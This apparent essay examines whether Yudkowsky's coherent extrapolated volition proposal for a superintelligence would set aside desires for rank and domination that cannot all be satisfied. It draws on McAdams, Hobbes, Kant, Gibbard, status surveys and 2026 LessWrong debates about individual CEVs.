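# Does coherent extrapolated volition set aside desires that cannot all be satisfied?

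## What does coherent extrapolated volition ask an AI to do?

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposes a goal for a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Under the proposal, known as CEV, the AI works out what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and had grown into the people they hope to be. It acts on those wishes where they agree strongly enough and leaves other matters open.

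CEV is a proposal for what such an AI should do if its builders can solve the other problems in building it. They would have to keep its goals stable while it rewrote its own code, and specify goals that a powerful system could not satisfy in some disastrous way. For example, an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea of programming an AI with a list of good values, because human psychology contains hundreds of drives. An AI that served only the ten on a programmer's list would sacrifice the rest, for example by taking away people's liberty to keep them safe. The list would also make its author's moral mistakes permanent. In the Arbital page *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, his later restatement of the proposal, he imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and having it pursue glorious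 deaths in battle. In the blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he calls the case against such lists "the first thing, the last thing, and the middle thing" he says about friendly AI.

Another answer is to have the AI do whatever people ask. Yudkowsky replies with a story, and he develops the whole proposal from it.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has respected his decision without helping him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

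He describes the helper's mistake in several ways. Fred will be disappointed when he opens the box. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and named A only because he guessed wrong. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have asked for B. These descriptions agree in this case, but they can conflict in others, since a person can be content with a choice they would not have made if they had known more. The story also leaves open what the helper should do. The helper could hand over box B, tell Fred where the diamond is, quietly move it into box A, or let Fred learn from his mistake.

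Extrapolation is the step from the actual Fred to a Fred who knows better. Here the step is small enough to miss. For a larger step, Yudkowsky makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what he would want the code of a superintelligent AI to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and different possible future Freds would write different programs. Yet today's Fred, who has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, would not want anyone to turn the solar system into paperclips. A person's volition can therefore be clear about what to avoid even when it is very uncertain about what to build.

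Yudkowsky introduces three quantities for judging how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is unpredictability in what the volition would be. Perhaps there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you did not get it you would complain.
- Distance is the difficulty of explaining the volition to your present self. At short distance you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation, and at medium distance only after long education and argument. At long distance you would find the volition incomprehensible.

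He called these quantities "ad hoc" and expected to replace them with something more principled. The Arbital restatement does not use them.

### The clauses of the 2004 definition

Yudkowsky wrote the definition as a series of short phrases, which he described as poetic, and then explained each one. The case of Fred and the boxes illustrates "knew more". But Fred's volition on the matter is muddled if he refuses to consider that the diamond might be in B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant at finding A empty.

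"Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, a person might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. The extra thought changes the person's method but not their aim.

The clause "were more the people we wished we were" can change a person's aims themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he must because Steve hurts people. Suppose the AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to be free of it, a hope that would grow stronger over the years. An extrapolated Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's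 volition and classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation. The correction comes entirely from Fred's own standards, so this clause would not correct a Fred who approved of his hatred and would go on approving of it.

The same clause can make a volition more or less predictable. If someone is unsure what kind of person to become, thousands of their later choices will depend on the answer, so their volition is harder to predict. But someone torn between Detroit and Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

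"Had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolated people develop in one another's company. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to model the person you would become by making every decision alone in a padded cell. He wanted the extrapolation to be accurate, since people do shape each other, and to capture the social forces that he hoped would make people nicer. He allowed that the extrapolated people might judge some influences, such as trash-talk television, not worth including.

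The next phrase, "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges," concerns spread, which arises where humanity's future depends on decisions that nobody has made yet. In those cases, the AI should keep the options open and wait. "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" concerns conflict between people, which can occur even when each person's volition is clear. The AI weighs how strong preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a slight and muddled preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and unmuddled one among 10%.

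The last condition, "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", means that a person's volition should include only the desires that the person would want it to include. Yudkowsky specifies that the AI checks whether Fred wants a given desire to count before it works out what Fred's volition calls for. Each person therefore decides which of their own desires count before anyone else's opinion is considered. He adds a companion phrase, "interpreted as we wish that interpreted", to cover the procedure's ability to rewrite or replace itself.

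### Coherence, influence and the weight of a "no"

The paper defines coherence as "strong agreement between many extrapolated individual volitions", provided that those volitions are free of muddle and spread on the point in question and that no strong disagreement counters them. Coherence increases as more people actively agree, and as they hold the wish with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people actively disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less. The paper uses "influence" to mean what the AI does to serve goals on which volitions cohere.

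Yudkowsky makes these rules more cautious in two ways. First, it should be easier for opponents to counter coherence than for supporters to create it. Second, the AI needs a great deal of agreement to steer humanity into one narrow future, but much less to keep humanity out of one. Distance, muddle and spread all weaken a "yes" faster than they weaken a "no", and the AI may even heed a warning from selves so remote that nobody alive would understand them.

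In his example, there is an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not follow. That may be a poor reason for the AI to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way rather than guess.

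Yudkowsky insists that the variables are matters of degree, but he gives no scale for the strength of a wish, no rate for trading its intensity against the number of people who share it, and no threshold above which the AI may act. The comparison of 60% with 10% is only a hedged illustration. Anyone who wants to know how a particular kind of desire would fare therefore has to argue from whether the rules make the AI more or less likely to act on it.

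### What the word "coherent" claims

Yudkowsky explains that the AI "should only act on the coherent parts", as quoted in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of CEV takes place. He has denied that the name means people's volitions will turn out to agree. Where an extrapolation could reach more than one result, the AI should keep acceptable options open and not make the choice itself. Yudkowsky had already written in the 2004 paper that the procedure does not force volitions to cohere, and that humanity may turn out to want nothing in the relevant sense.

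Yudkowsky still expected a good deal of agreement, because many disputes rest on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning. Others come from impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were, or from decisions that we would not want our volitions to include. If the extrapolation still produced no coherence, he would let the programmers try another plausible definition of "want" from a small range, but not manufacture an agreement.

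Arbital gives a simple example in which the procedure finds that people agree in not wanting a runaway AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the killing and leave the choice of toppings to people. If the procedure finds no agreement even about the killing, the programmers have more likely picked a silly definition of volition than found a real disagreement.

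Yudkowsky has also suggested approaches other than leaving the disputed part alone. In an example on the same Arbital page, two people ask for juice, but the helper can bring only one kind. If there is no juice they both like, the helper should find one that one person likes and the other can tolerate, and flip a coin to decide whose taste wins. In *Aligned to whom?*, on the If Anyone Builds It site, the online companion to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have the AI look for shared higher-level principles to fall back on when a moral disagreement is fundamental. Abstaining, flipping a coin and appealing to a shared principle can give quite different results in the same dispute, and Yudkowsky has not ranked them.

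### A starting procedure and a finished society

Two days after writing the paper, Yudkowsky decided that he had conflated two projects, and the published text includes his correction. In one project, CEV is an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that determines what arrangement humanity would want and is then replaced by it, whether that is a different AI, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. In the other, CEV keeps running as the background to everyday life, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live".

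For the second project, he also suggests that the AI should set a few universal background rules, not optimise the details of individual lives, and that people should be able to learn and understand those rules in reasonable time. He keeps such additions out of the starting procedure because they are guesses, each one adds a chance of error, and removing a built-in rule later is harder than adding a missing one.

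In the same correction, he also reclassifies the rules on coherence and influence as extras. He worries that if every change to the procedure needed broad agreement, humanity might never get far from what the programmers first wrote. He would accept compromise when people write ordinary rules, but not when they write rules about rules, because people would hardly ever abolish a requirement to compromise if they had to compromise on how to abolish it. The coherence rules might still appear in the starting procedure, but only if they do not block changes to it, and "a sufficiently strong win" might rewrite the procedure entirely.

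As first stated, the coherence rules keep a desire blocked for as long as enough people object to it. The correction would let a large enough bloc replace those rules, along with whatever protection they gave to objectors. Yudkowsky accepts this consequence, granting that if 80% of extrapolated humanity formed one bloc and 20% another, the larger might vote to disenfranchise the smaller. He declines to write a bill of rights into the starting procedure because he thinks he would get some of the rights wrong, though he guesses that the procedure's successor would have one. He does contemplate a different safeguard, a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only say yes or no.

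He guessed that people would want the AI to give civilisation only "emergency first aid" and leave the rest of the future for them to decide.

### The proposal's present standing

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might scrap CEV within a year. He kept it but postponed its use. Arbital's restatement presents CEV as what to do with a superintelligence once its builders are extremely confident that they can aim it at a complicated target. On this view, the first such AI should carry out limited tasks instead, because CEV gives an AI an open-ended mission, its definition refers back to itself, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to specify. The restatement's short definition still gives the idealised person better knowledge, fuller consideration of arguments, and greater self-knowledge and self-control, but it no longer mentions growing up together.

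Arbital's account of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) keeps the principle that a minority can prevail. Most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world with a superintelligence, so a small group that strongly opposes it should be able to stop it. Arbital explains this with the parliamentary model, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised for people unsure which of several ethical theories is right. In that model, each theory has limited influence, much of which can go toward a decision that is especially important under that theory. Arbital applies the model to CEV by giving the influence to people instead of theories, so that they can use it on what matters most to them. Everyone now living counts equally, mainly because that is the easiest line for strangers to agree on. A commenter on the page disputes this, arguing that someone rich might prefer weights based on present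 influence, and someone with many children might want future generations to count.

By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares called CEV "our own stab" at the question of whose values an AI should serve, and treated that question as a distraction from the need to halt superintelligence development. They still recommend extrapolating the volition of all living humans if the time ever comes to implement CEV.

Other researchers doubt that there is a common volition to find. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, cite the CEV paper as an example of the view that people share a hidden objective and disagree only through misunderstanding. They hold that societies work because they have ways of managing conflicts that no argument will remove. Their description of CEV is too strong, since Yudkowsky allowed that humanity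 might want nothing coherent, but their argument does count against his expectation that most disagreement would disappear on reflection. *Positive Alignment* (2026) counts CEV as a forerunner of its own programme, which aims at human flourishing, but it also does not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that agreement is not enough, because even coherent and legitimate preferences often drive societies into dysfunction. They would hold AI to fixed minimum standards of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Much of their evidence concerns what people reward in the moment, such as flattery from a chatbot, and CEV starts from the same distrust of momentary wishes. They even defend their standards as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is close to an appeal to volition.

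People on LessWrong have begun to speak of a single person's CEV. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that most people, including dictators, would want a flourishing world once they had time to reflect and no longer had to fight to keep power. A reply, *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* (2026), disagrees. One commenter on the reply guesses, without survey data, that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy. Commenters on the first post object that some people enjoy dominating others for its own sake and might still endorse that desire after any amount of reflection. No one else's volition opposes such a desire when the AI extrapolates only one person, but under the 2004 proposal the AI would also have to consider the volitions of everyone who would be dominated.

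## When is a conflict between desires built in?

Someone who wants to dominate others and people who want no master cannot all get their way, and making everyone richer would not help. Many everyday conflicts are easier to resolve. In Yudkowsky's example, two people want different juices and the helper can bring only one kind, so a second trip would settle the conflict. A superintelligence could resolve a great many conflicts like this by providing more. The conflicts that matter most for CEV are therefore the ones that would remain however abundant resources became.

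In *Relative Preferences* (1992), the legal scholar Richard McAdams says that all preferences compete in one sense, because people want more than there is. But he calls a conflict "inherent", or built in, if "no amount of resources could resolve" it. Two people who both want more land have a conflict that more land would end, but if each wants to have the most land, they will still be in conflict however much land there is.

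McAdams opens with the case of a Texas mother who asked a man to kill the mother of her daughter's chief rival for the school cheerleading team, hoping the death would distract the rival. He thinks the mother wanted higher standing for her daughter. The school could have solved a shortage of places by admitting every girl who applied, but joining a team that took everyone would not have raised her daughter's standing.

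Some goods are harder to classify because nobody can make more of them. Yvette Drissen, in *A Losing Game*, traces a confusion about such goods to the term "positional good". The economist Fred Hirsch coined it in 1976 for things in fixed supply, such as Rembrandts and beachfront land, which go to whoever has the higher relative income. Many philosophers now use it for a good whose value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. A beach house can be positional in both senses, but only the second has to do with rank. If an AI could build an artificial coast, a house there would satisfy a buyer who wants sand and a view of the sea, but a buyer who wants the neighbours' envy would be no better off once the neighbours had moved there too. Two collectors who each insist on owning the same original Rembrandt also have a built-in conflict, even if neither cares about rank.

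### The four conditions

According to McAdams, a conflict over rank is built in only if people compare themselves with each other, use the same scale, seek incompatible positions on it, and can tell when they have failed.

People could avoid a good deal of conflict by comparing themselves only with those who rank below them, but he doubts that they can keep this up. Nobody learns much from a comparison they already know they will win, and not everyone can have friends, neighbours and colleagues who rank lower than they do. Television and chance meetings also force people into comparisons they didn't choose.

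People's desires to feel superior are easier to satisfy together when they judge themselves on different scales. If one of two friends is the better runner and the other is the better cook, each can feel superior by caring most about their own talent. There is evidence that people tend to give most weight to whatever they are good at. But large parts of a society share some scales, such as wealth and good looks, and the idea of social status would make little sense if they did not.

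The condition that people can tell when they have failed fits McAdams's purpose, since he is interested in the satisfaction people get from their rank. Far more than half of a group can believe that they are in the top half on a vague scale, such as sense of humour, but not on published class ranks or hair loss.

This condition fits CEV less well. Fred wanted the diamond, and falsely believing he had it would not have satisfied that desire. Similarly, two people who each want to be the funniest person in town have desires that cannot both be satisfied, even if both always believe they are the funniest. Extrapolation would also correct any false belief. Ignorance could remove the conflict only for people who want to feel superior and do not mind whether they are, since a whole town could have that feeling at once.

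### Counting the places

Under the condition about incompatible positions, desires conflict whenever more than *n* people want to be in the top *n* places. For example, two people cannot both come first, and eleven cannot all be in the top ten.

The rule assumes that each place holds one person, so ties can change the result. McAdams works through several cases with three people. He counts someone as having at least average rank if they have at least as many people below them as above. With names added, his cases look like this:

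| Alice wants | Bob wants | Carol wants | Can all three succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least average rank | At least average rank | At least average rank | Yes, in a three-way tie |
| First place | At least average rank | At least average rank | No |
| First place | At least average rank | To avoid last place | No |
| First place | At least average rank | Nothing in particular | Yes, in the order Alice, Bob, Carol |

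In the three-way tie, nobody has anyone above or below them, so all three are at least average. Once Alice wants first place, the tie no longer satisfies her. If she moves ahead of the other two and they stay tied, Bob and Carol each have one person above them and nobody below, so both are below average. If Bob then moves ahead of Carol, he reaches the average but she is last.

Their desires also conflict when Carol wants only to avoid last place. She can accept a tie with Bob, but Bob cannot, and he can reach the average only by putting her last. The conflict disappears if Carol does not care about rank at all.

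The conflict would return if a fourth person also wanted first place. The two rivals could not both be first, and if both ranked above Bob, he would have two people above him and only Carol below. McAdams extends this to a whole population in which some people want the top, some want at least the average and the rest do not care. If the people who want the top outnumber those who do not care, some people must fail to get what they want, because those who want at least the average need enough others below them.

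If ties are possible, "I want to be at the top" can mean two things. The person may want nobody above them, which everyone could have at once if all were equal, or they may want everybody else below them, which at most one person can have. An AI extrapolating someone's volition would have to determine which they meant before it could tell whether the desire must conflict with anyone else's.

People may care about how far apart they are as well as who is ahead. Suppose Alice wants a clear lead, while Bob and Carol each want at least the average amount of whatever they are comparing. As Alice pulls ahead, she raises the average, so Bob and Carol have to catch up, which reduces her lead.

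But when people near the top care only about their rank and people near the bottom care only about the size of the gap, they may all succeed. McAdams adapts an example from the judge Richard Posner, in which parents can buy a growth hormone for their children. Some people want to be in the tallest quarter of the population, others want to avoid being in the shortest 40%, and the rest want only to be within 10% of the average height. A child in the last group who has a growth deficiency could take the hormone and reach the desired height without anyone else losing out. A child of average height who took it to join the tallest quarter would have to push someone else out.

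McAdams describes such contests as zero-sum. Drissen objects that a game is zero-sum only if one side loses exactly as much as the other gains, which is rarely true of real competition for jobs, votes or status. She prefers "win-lose", meaning that one party can do better only if another does worse. So the conflict between Alice and Bob can be built in even if first place matters far more to Alice than to Bob.

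### Sharing a desire without sharing an outcome

Suppose everyone on Earth sincerely says, "I should be first." They all agree on the sentence, but each is asking for a different world, and no two of those worlds can both exist.

Wishes that contain the word "I" do not always conflict. "I should be free from pain" refers to a different person each time someone says it, but one world could satisfy everyone who did. "I should be first" also refers to a different person each time, but only one of those people can be first. "Nobody should be in pain" describes the same world whoever says it. So people can want the same outcome, want different but compatible outcomes, or have the same kind of wish and want outcomes that exclude one another. An AI looking for agreement about who should be first might find that everyone agrees if it compares their wishes, or that nobody does if it compares the worlds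 that would satisfy them.

Hobbes described this problem in *De Cive*, whose English version appeared in 1651. He argues that people seek company for gain or for glory, and by glory he means a good opinion of oneself. He says that if all men have glory, or honour, then "no man hath it", because both "consist in comparison and precellence" (superiority). He concludes that no large or lasting society can begin from a desire for glory.

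Hobbes thinks that people more often want to hurt each other because they want the same thing and can "neither enjoy in common, nor yet divide it". The strongest then takes it by force. A second copy of the thing would settle many of these quarrels. But people who want glory want to be above one another, so giving everyone more of it would not satisfy them.

In *The Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant argues against philosophers who thought that the desire for happiness could serve as a moral law because everyone has it. He replies that each person wants their own welfare, so sharing this desire does not mean wanting the same outcome. Their aims may happen to fit together, but nothing guarantees it. His example is the pledge that Francis I of France supposedly made to the Emperor Charles V when both wanted Milan: "What my brother Charles wishes that I wish also."

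The kings' desires could conflict even if neither wanted to outrank the other. If they wanted Milan for its taxes, another rich city might have satisfied one of them, but no other territory would have helped if each wanted to be the sole ruler of Milan itself. In that second case, Francis could have got everything he wanted while Charles ruled a larger empire elsewhere, which would not be true if Francis had wanted to outrank him.

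In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), Allan Gibbard discusses a conflict in which two people want different things and neither wants to be above the other. In a common version, each owns a white shirt and a blue shirt. One wants their shirts to match and the other wants them to differ. If both wear white, the one who wants to differ changes to blue. The other then changes to blue to match, the first goes back to white, and so on without end. Each is free to choose a shirt, but in every combination one of them would rather change.

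This conflict is also built in, because more shirts would not resolve it. In *Nash Consistent Representation of Constitutions*, Peleg, Peters and Storcken (2002) respond to what they call the Gibbard paradox by studying rules that have a stable outcome whatever people's preferences, meaning one where nobody can do better by changing only their own action. Such rules might end the constant changing of shirts, but the two shirts still could not match and differ at the same time.

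However, if the person who wants to match would be happy to match anybody, a third person with the right shirt could resolve the conflict. The same is true of some desires for rank, since a chess player who would be happy to beat anybody needs only an opponent who does not mind losing. Finding someone else cannot resolve the conflict if the desire is about one particular person or about everyone.

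### Spite, and rank as a means to something else

A person who wants to outrank you and a person who hates you may both be pleased when you lose money. McAdams separates them by asking whether their satisfaction depends on a comparison. Someone with a rank desire cares how your possessions compare with theirs, while someone who hates you wants you to have less, however much they have themselves. If everybody's possessions doubled, a person who wanted to be twice as rich as you would be no closer to that goal and no further from it, but a person who hated you would be annoyed that you had more.

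Sadism differs from a desire for rank for the same reason. A sadist and their victim have a built-in conflict, since the sadist wants the victim to suffer and the victim does not want to. But everyone could be free from suffering at once, so the victim's wish would not conflict with anyone's if there were no sadists. Two people who both want first place have the same kind of wish, and their wishes still cannot both be satisfied.

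People also want rank for what they can get with it. Drissen gives the example of a master's degree, which is less useful for getting a job when more applicants have one. A graduate who wanted only an interesting job would stop caring about other people's degrees if there were enough interesting jobs, so more resources could end the conflict. They could not let two people each be the sole leader of the same political party, but one of them might want the post in order to carry out a policy and be content if the other carried it out instead.

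It can be hard to tell when people want rank only as a means to something else. Adam Smith, whom McAdams quotes at length, thought that people pursue riches mainly so that others will notice them with sympathy and approval. Someone who wants sympathy does not need everyone else to go without it. But if people have only so much attention to give, and give most of it to the rich, the desire for sympathy will make people compete to be richer than others. A desire for rank in the strict sense would remain even if everyone could have as much attention as they liked.

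### How many people want rank?

In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people to choose between having more of something than everyone else and having a larger amount but less than everyone else. For example, one choice was between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000. According to Harvard Magazine, they gave 12 such questions to 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health. On the income question, 48% of respondents chose to earn more than others, even though everyone would be richer under the other option.

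These respondents said they would give up half their income for higher rank, but they were people at one school answering hypothetical questions, and their answers varied with the subject. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes the researchers' finding that concern with rank was among the strongest for physical attractiveness and intelligence, and weakest for vacation time. In a follow-up published in 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found that health and safety were among the things for which people cared least about rank. People also cared less about rank for bad things, such as unpleasant dental work, than for good things, such as eating out.

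Surveys differ on who cares most about rank. Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of age, gender or income in 2005. In another survey quoted in the same post, women cared more than men about relative income and consumption, and students of economics, law and social science chose based on rank more often than students of technology and natural science. The 48% is therefore a risky estimate for humanity, although concern with rank is clearly not confined to a few unusual people.

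The differences between topics do not show whether people want rank for its own sake or only for its benefits. Being more attractive than others may help someone find a partner, and being more intelligent may help them get a job, while extra holiday is pleasant even if your neighbours get more. People who wanted only the benefits might therefore give much the same answers as people who wanted rank for its own sake.

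Vostroknutov (2007), in *Preferences over Consumption and Status*, reports a laboratory experiment that he and Aldo Rustichini ran with real money in 2006. Participants played a game of skill and could then subtract money from one another's winnings. They subtracted it from people who had won more than they had, which wiped out nearly half of the total winnings. In a related brain-imaging study, the researchers found activity in two regions associated with reward when participants compared their winnings with those of others.

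This is better evidence than a questionnaire that people will act to bring down those above them. The participants took money from people who had won more, so they do not seem to have acted from general malice. But some may have disliked inequality, and a participant who wanted everyone to have the same amount would also take money from the highest winners, without wishing to finish ahead. Others may have thought the winners had been lucky, or felt annoyed at losing.

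Vostroknutov shows that there is a more general obstacle to working out people's motives from their choices. Suppose that a person's total satisfaction *U* is the sum of what they get from their own possessions, *C*, and what they get from comparing them with other people's, *S*:

*U*(own, others) = *C*(own) + *S*(own, others)

An observer who sees only the person's choices can replace *C* with any other function of their own possessions, *g*, and make up for the change in the other term:

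*U*(own, others) = *g*(own) + [*S*(own, others) + *C*(own) − *g*(own)]

The total is the same as before, so both versions predict the same choices. One observer could conclude that the person cares mostly about possessions, and another that they care mostly about status. No choice the person made among the same group of people would show which observer was right.

Vostroknutov's solution is to observe the person in different groups. Students may go three days without sleep to join a fraternity, but they would not do it at home with their families at Christmas. This suggests that they do it for status in the fraternity. But they might instead enjoy going without sleep and avoid it at home because they would lose their families' respect. To rule this out, he wants the groups to overlap, as when a student's brother belongs to the same fraternity. With enough such observations, and some assumptions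 about how people's preferences work, he can separate the two terms.

Even then, the status term would measure only how much the student cared about comparisons with the others, not whether he wanted to rank above them for its own sake or because high-ranking members got more friends and better jobs. To find that out, someone would have to take away every benefit of high rank and see whether he still wanted high rank.

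The evidence also concerns how people now choose between two incomes. The 48% might have chosen differently after the years of learning and reflection that CEV imagines. They might also have wished they cared less about what other people earned.

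## Would rank desires be removed before anyone's wishes are compared?

If most people would prefer, on reflection, to care less about rank, CEV might never have to settle a conflict over it. Each person's volition includes only the desires that person wants it to include, so a desire someone had rejected would never be compared with anyone else's. The designers could also write a rule that excludes rank desires, regardless of what the people who have them think.

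### Fred's hatred and Fred's ambition

Yudkowsky's example of a disowned desire is Fred's wish to kill Steve. Fred gives a false reason for it, his own principles condemn it, and he hopes to be free of the hatred behind it one day. Yudkowsky compares the horror Fred would then feel at his earlier self with his regret at choosing the wrong box. He suspects that if people routinely edited their own personalities, they would see little difference between the two.

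Suppose that Fred wants to outrank Steve instead of killing him. He might run for mayor and say that he wants to mend the roads, when he really wants to be more important than Steve, who sits on the council. Arbital describes a similar case of self-deception, in which someone campaigns for a ban on green shoes and believes they are doing it out of kindness. They then see a printout of their own emotions, find a good deal of bitterness toward people who wear green shoes, and change their mind. If Fred saw such a printout, he might be ashamed of his motive and withdraw from the election. But he might also see nothing wrong with wanting to be above Steve, and then self-knowledge would not remove the desire.

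Whether he is ashamed will depend on his principles, and people disagree much more about ambition than about murder. Many religions treat pride and envy as sins, yet many believers tell their children to aim for the top of the class. Someone who finds envy shameful and ambition admirable could disown the pain they feel at a neighbour's success but keep the desire to outdo the neighbour.

Fred also hopes to stop hating. Some people would be just as glad to stop comparing themselves with others, because it makes them miserable. This is probably worse for people who usually lose the comparison, so those near the bottom might give up the desire for rank more readily than those near the top. Someone whose ideal self is a champion would want rank more as they grew into that ideal. Arbital notes that giving people more self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should control the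 others. The answer seems easy for Fred, because only his hatred makes him want to kill, but pride may be one of the standards by which a proud person judges everything else.

Some people might give up a rank desire because of the harm it does. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family until a long conversation about how revenge affects civilisations changes their mind. Contests for rank waste effort and ruin friendships, so a similar conversation might persuade some contestants. But a superintelligence could prevent much of that harm, and then the argument would no longer be convincing.

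People could also approve of a desire and still not want the AI to act on it. Yudkowsky's procedure depends on whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition, not on whether he is glad to have it. A runner who wants to win a race doesn't usually want anyone to trip the others, and would take no pride in a victory that an AI had arranged. The runner could leave out the wish to win and ask only that there still be races. This might exclude many rank desires, since people often want to earn their rank. It would not exclude the desires of people who, like many heirs, are happy to be on top however they got there.

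Someone willing to leave out a rank desire might hesitate if others kept theirs. If the AI is going to consider Steve's wish to be above Fred, Fred has a reason to include his own wish to offset it, although both might prefer that neither wish counted. The clause about growing up together might give them the chance to agree to leave both out. But each controls only his own desires at this stage, and Yudkowsky describes no way for Fred to make his choice depend on Steve's.

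### Is a zero-sum wish a mistake?

In an early discussion on LessWrong, commenters asked whether people should correct their own desire for status. Computer engineer Wei Dai compared wanting high status in some small group with scope insensitivity, the tendency to care hardly more about the suffering of a thousand people than about the suffering of one. People evolved to have both, and both seemed "crazy" to Dai.

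Another commenter suggested testing whether social contests are zero-sum or leave people worse off overall. The commenter argued that many are or do, and that for the purposes of CEV such elements are bad in the way that scope insensitivity is bad. Dai replied that he had been asking what individuals should value now, not what CEV should do, and that he wasn't sure the difference between zero-sum and positive-sum was very relevant. Someone else pointed out that wanting status is not logically inconsistent.

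Dai was right to doubt the test. People can discover their own scope insensitivity by comparing their judgments. Someone who believes that every life matters equally, but would pay the same to save two thousand birds as two hundred thousand, is inconsistent even if nobody else exists. Fred's desires conflicted with each other, but a person who wants first place may have no such inconsistency, because their desire conflicts with other people's.

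Applying the test at this stage would also remove too many wishes. If a built-in conflict were enough to make a wish defective, a victim's wish to be left alone would be as defective as a sadist's wish to hurt them. Keeping the victim's wish while discarding the sadist's requires a further reason, such as the sadist's motive or the harm to the victim.

Dai had a different reason for caring less about status. He thought that social life consists largely of status and alliance games whose outcomes matter little in the larger scheme of things, and he found that he cared less about the games once he saw this. He admitted that he was his only example. His opponent in the thread replied that people don't give up tasty food when they learn that taste evolved as a rough chemical test for nutrients. The opponent added that any goal can look pointless in the larger scheme of things, and that low status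 is a built-in source of pain for many people.

CEV would extrapolate each person separately, so it would not have to decide whether Dai or his opponent was right about people in general. Dai's desire for status might fade while his opponent's remained. The exchange is some evidence that this would happen, since two thoughtful people considered the same argument and only one reported that it had changed what he wanted.

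### A ruler with no rivals to fear

A 2026 dispute on the same forum concerned people whose desire for rank has had terrible consequences. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argues that rulers commit most of their cruelties to stay in power. He draws on *The Dictator's Handbook*, a book on how autocrats survive. A ruler who depends on a small group of insiders has to buy them off, crush his rivals and keep everyone else down, whatever he would prefer. If he could never lose power, he could stop doing these things.

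Habryka adds that people rise to power mainly through competence, so a ruler need not be much crueller than his subjects. He guesses that Putin is at about the 90th percentile for evil, and that people exaggerate how wicked their enemies' leaders are. He claims that nearly all humans, including bad ones, have friends, a sense of beauty and people they wish well, and that these would shape what they did with unlimited power, though he does not claim that all minds become good when they become wise.

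The argument does less to remove rank desires than it may seem to. Habryka accepts that Putin probably loves the adoration and respect he can demand, but expects this to do little damage because admirers don't have to suffer. The best design for beings that exist only to admire a ruler would probably leave out the capacity for suffering, just as the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mindless mass of growing muscle and fat. In Habryka's hopeful picture, then, the ruler still ranks above his admirers. That might satisfy a ruler who wants admiration, but not one who wants to rank above the particular people who once looked down on him.

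His critics think that cruelty and domination can become ends in themselves. Their best argument is one commenter's example of a religious zealot. The zealot may at first want sinners in hell because God wills it, in which case learning that there is no God would end the desire. But over the years, a world with sinners in hell may become his idea of justice, and then he could keep the desire even after losing his faith. A ruler might likewise start humiliating rivals because he has to and end up wanting a world in which he has somebody to humiliate. Habryka replied to a similar point that ordinary reflection works against such habits, because people get bored and can imagine having lived differently.

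When the same critic said that cruelty seems to be part of the normal set of human values, another commenter answered that people might all start with it and still reliably discard it. The same point applies to the desire for rank. The survey answers and experiments on status show how common that desire is today, but people could still give it up.

A reply post from May 2026 argues that the result could depend on the order in which someone gains knowledge and self-control. Its example is Hitler. If he first learned enough economics, sociology and psychology, he might see that he had blamed Jews for things they hadn't caused. If he first gained the ability to edit his own mind, he might make his hatred permanent before learning anything that would weaken it. The same could happen to a desire for supremacy. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's procedure covers all the possible paths, so their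 differences would appear as spread in the person's volition. That would make the AI less willing to act on the desire for supremacy, but it would not remove the desire.

One participant looked for real people who had lived without pressure and chose hereditary rulers. This commenter estimated that about half of them ruled fairly well, while the others served the nobles around them and neglected the commoners. Another participant wondered how far to trust such histories, since kings have an incentive to blame their advisers. Even the rulers who governed well tell us little about the desire for rank, because a king can be generous to his subjects and still enjoy being king.

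Habryka's case is fairly persuasive about cruelty that serves a purpose, since the purpose would be gone. It is weaker about people who like being above others, because nothing they learned about the world would show that they were mistaken. Yudkowsky was unsure how many people want to be kinder than they are. He thought it unlikely that most of humanity had no such wish, but called his reasoning "worthless" because it rested on impressions. He also took seriously the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to be nice, and some of those people might still want to rank above others.

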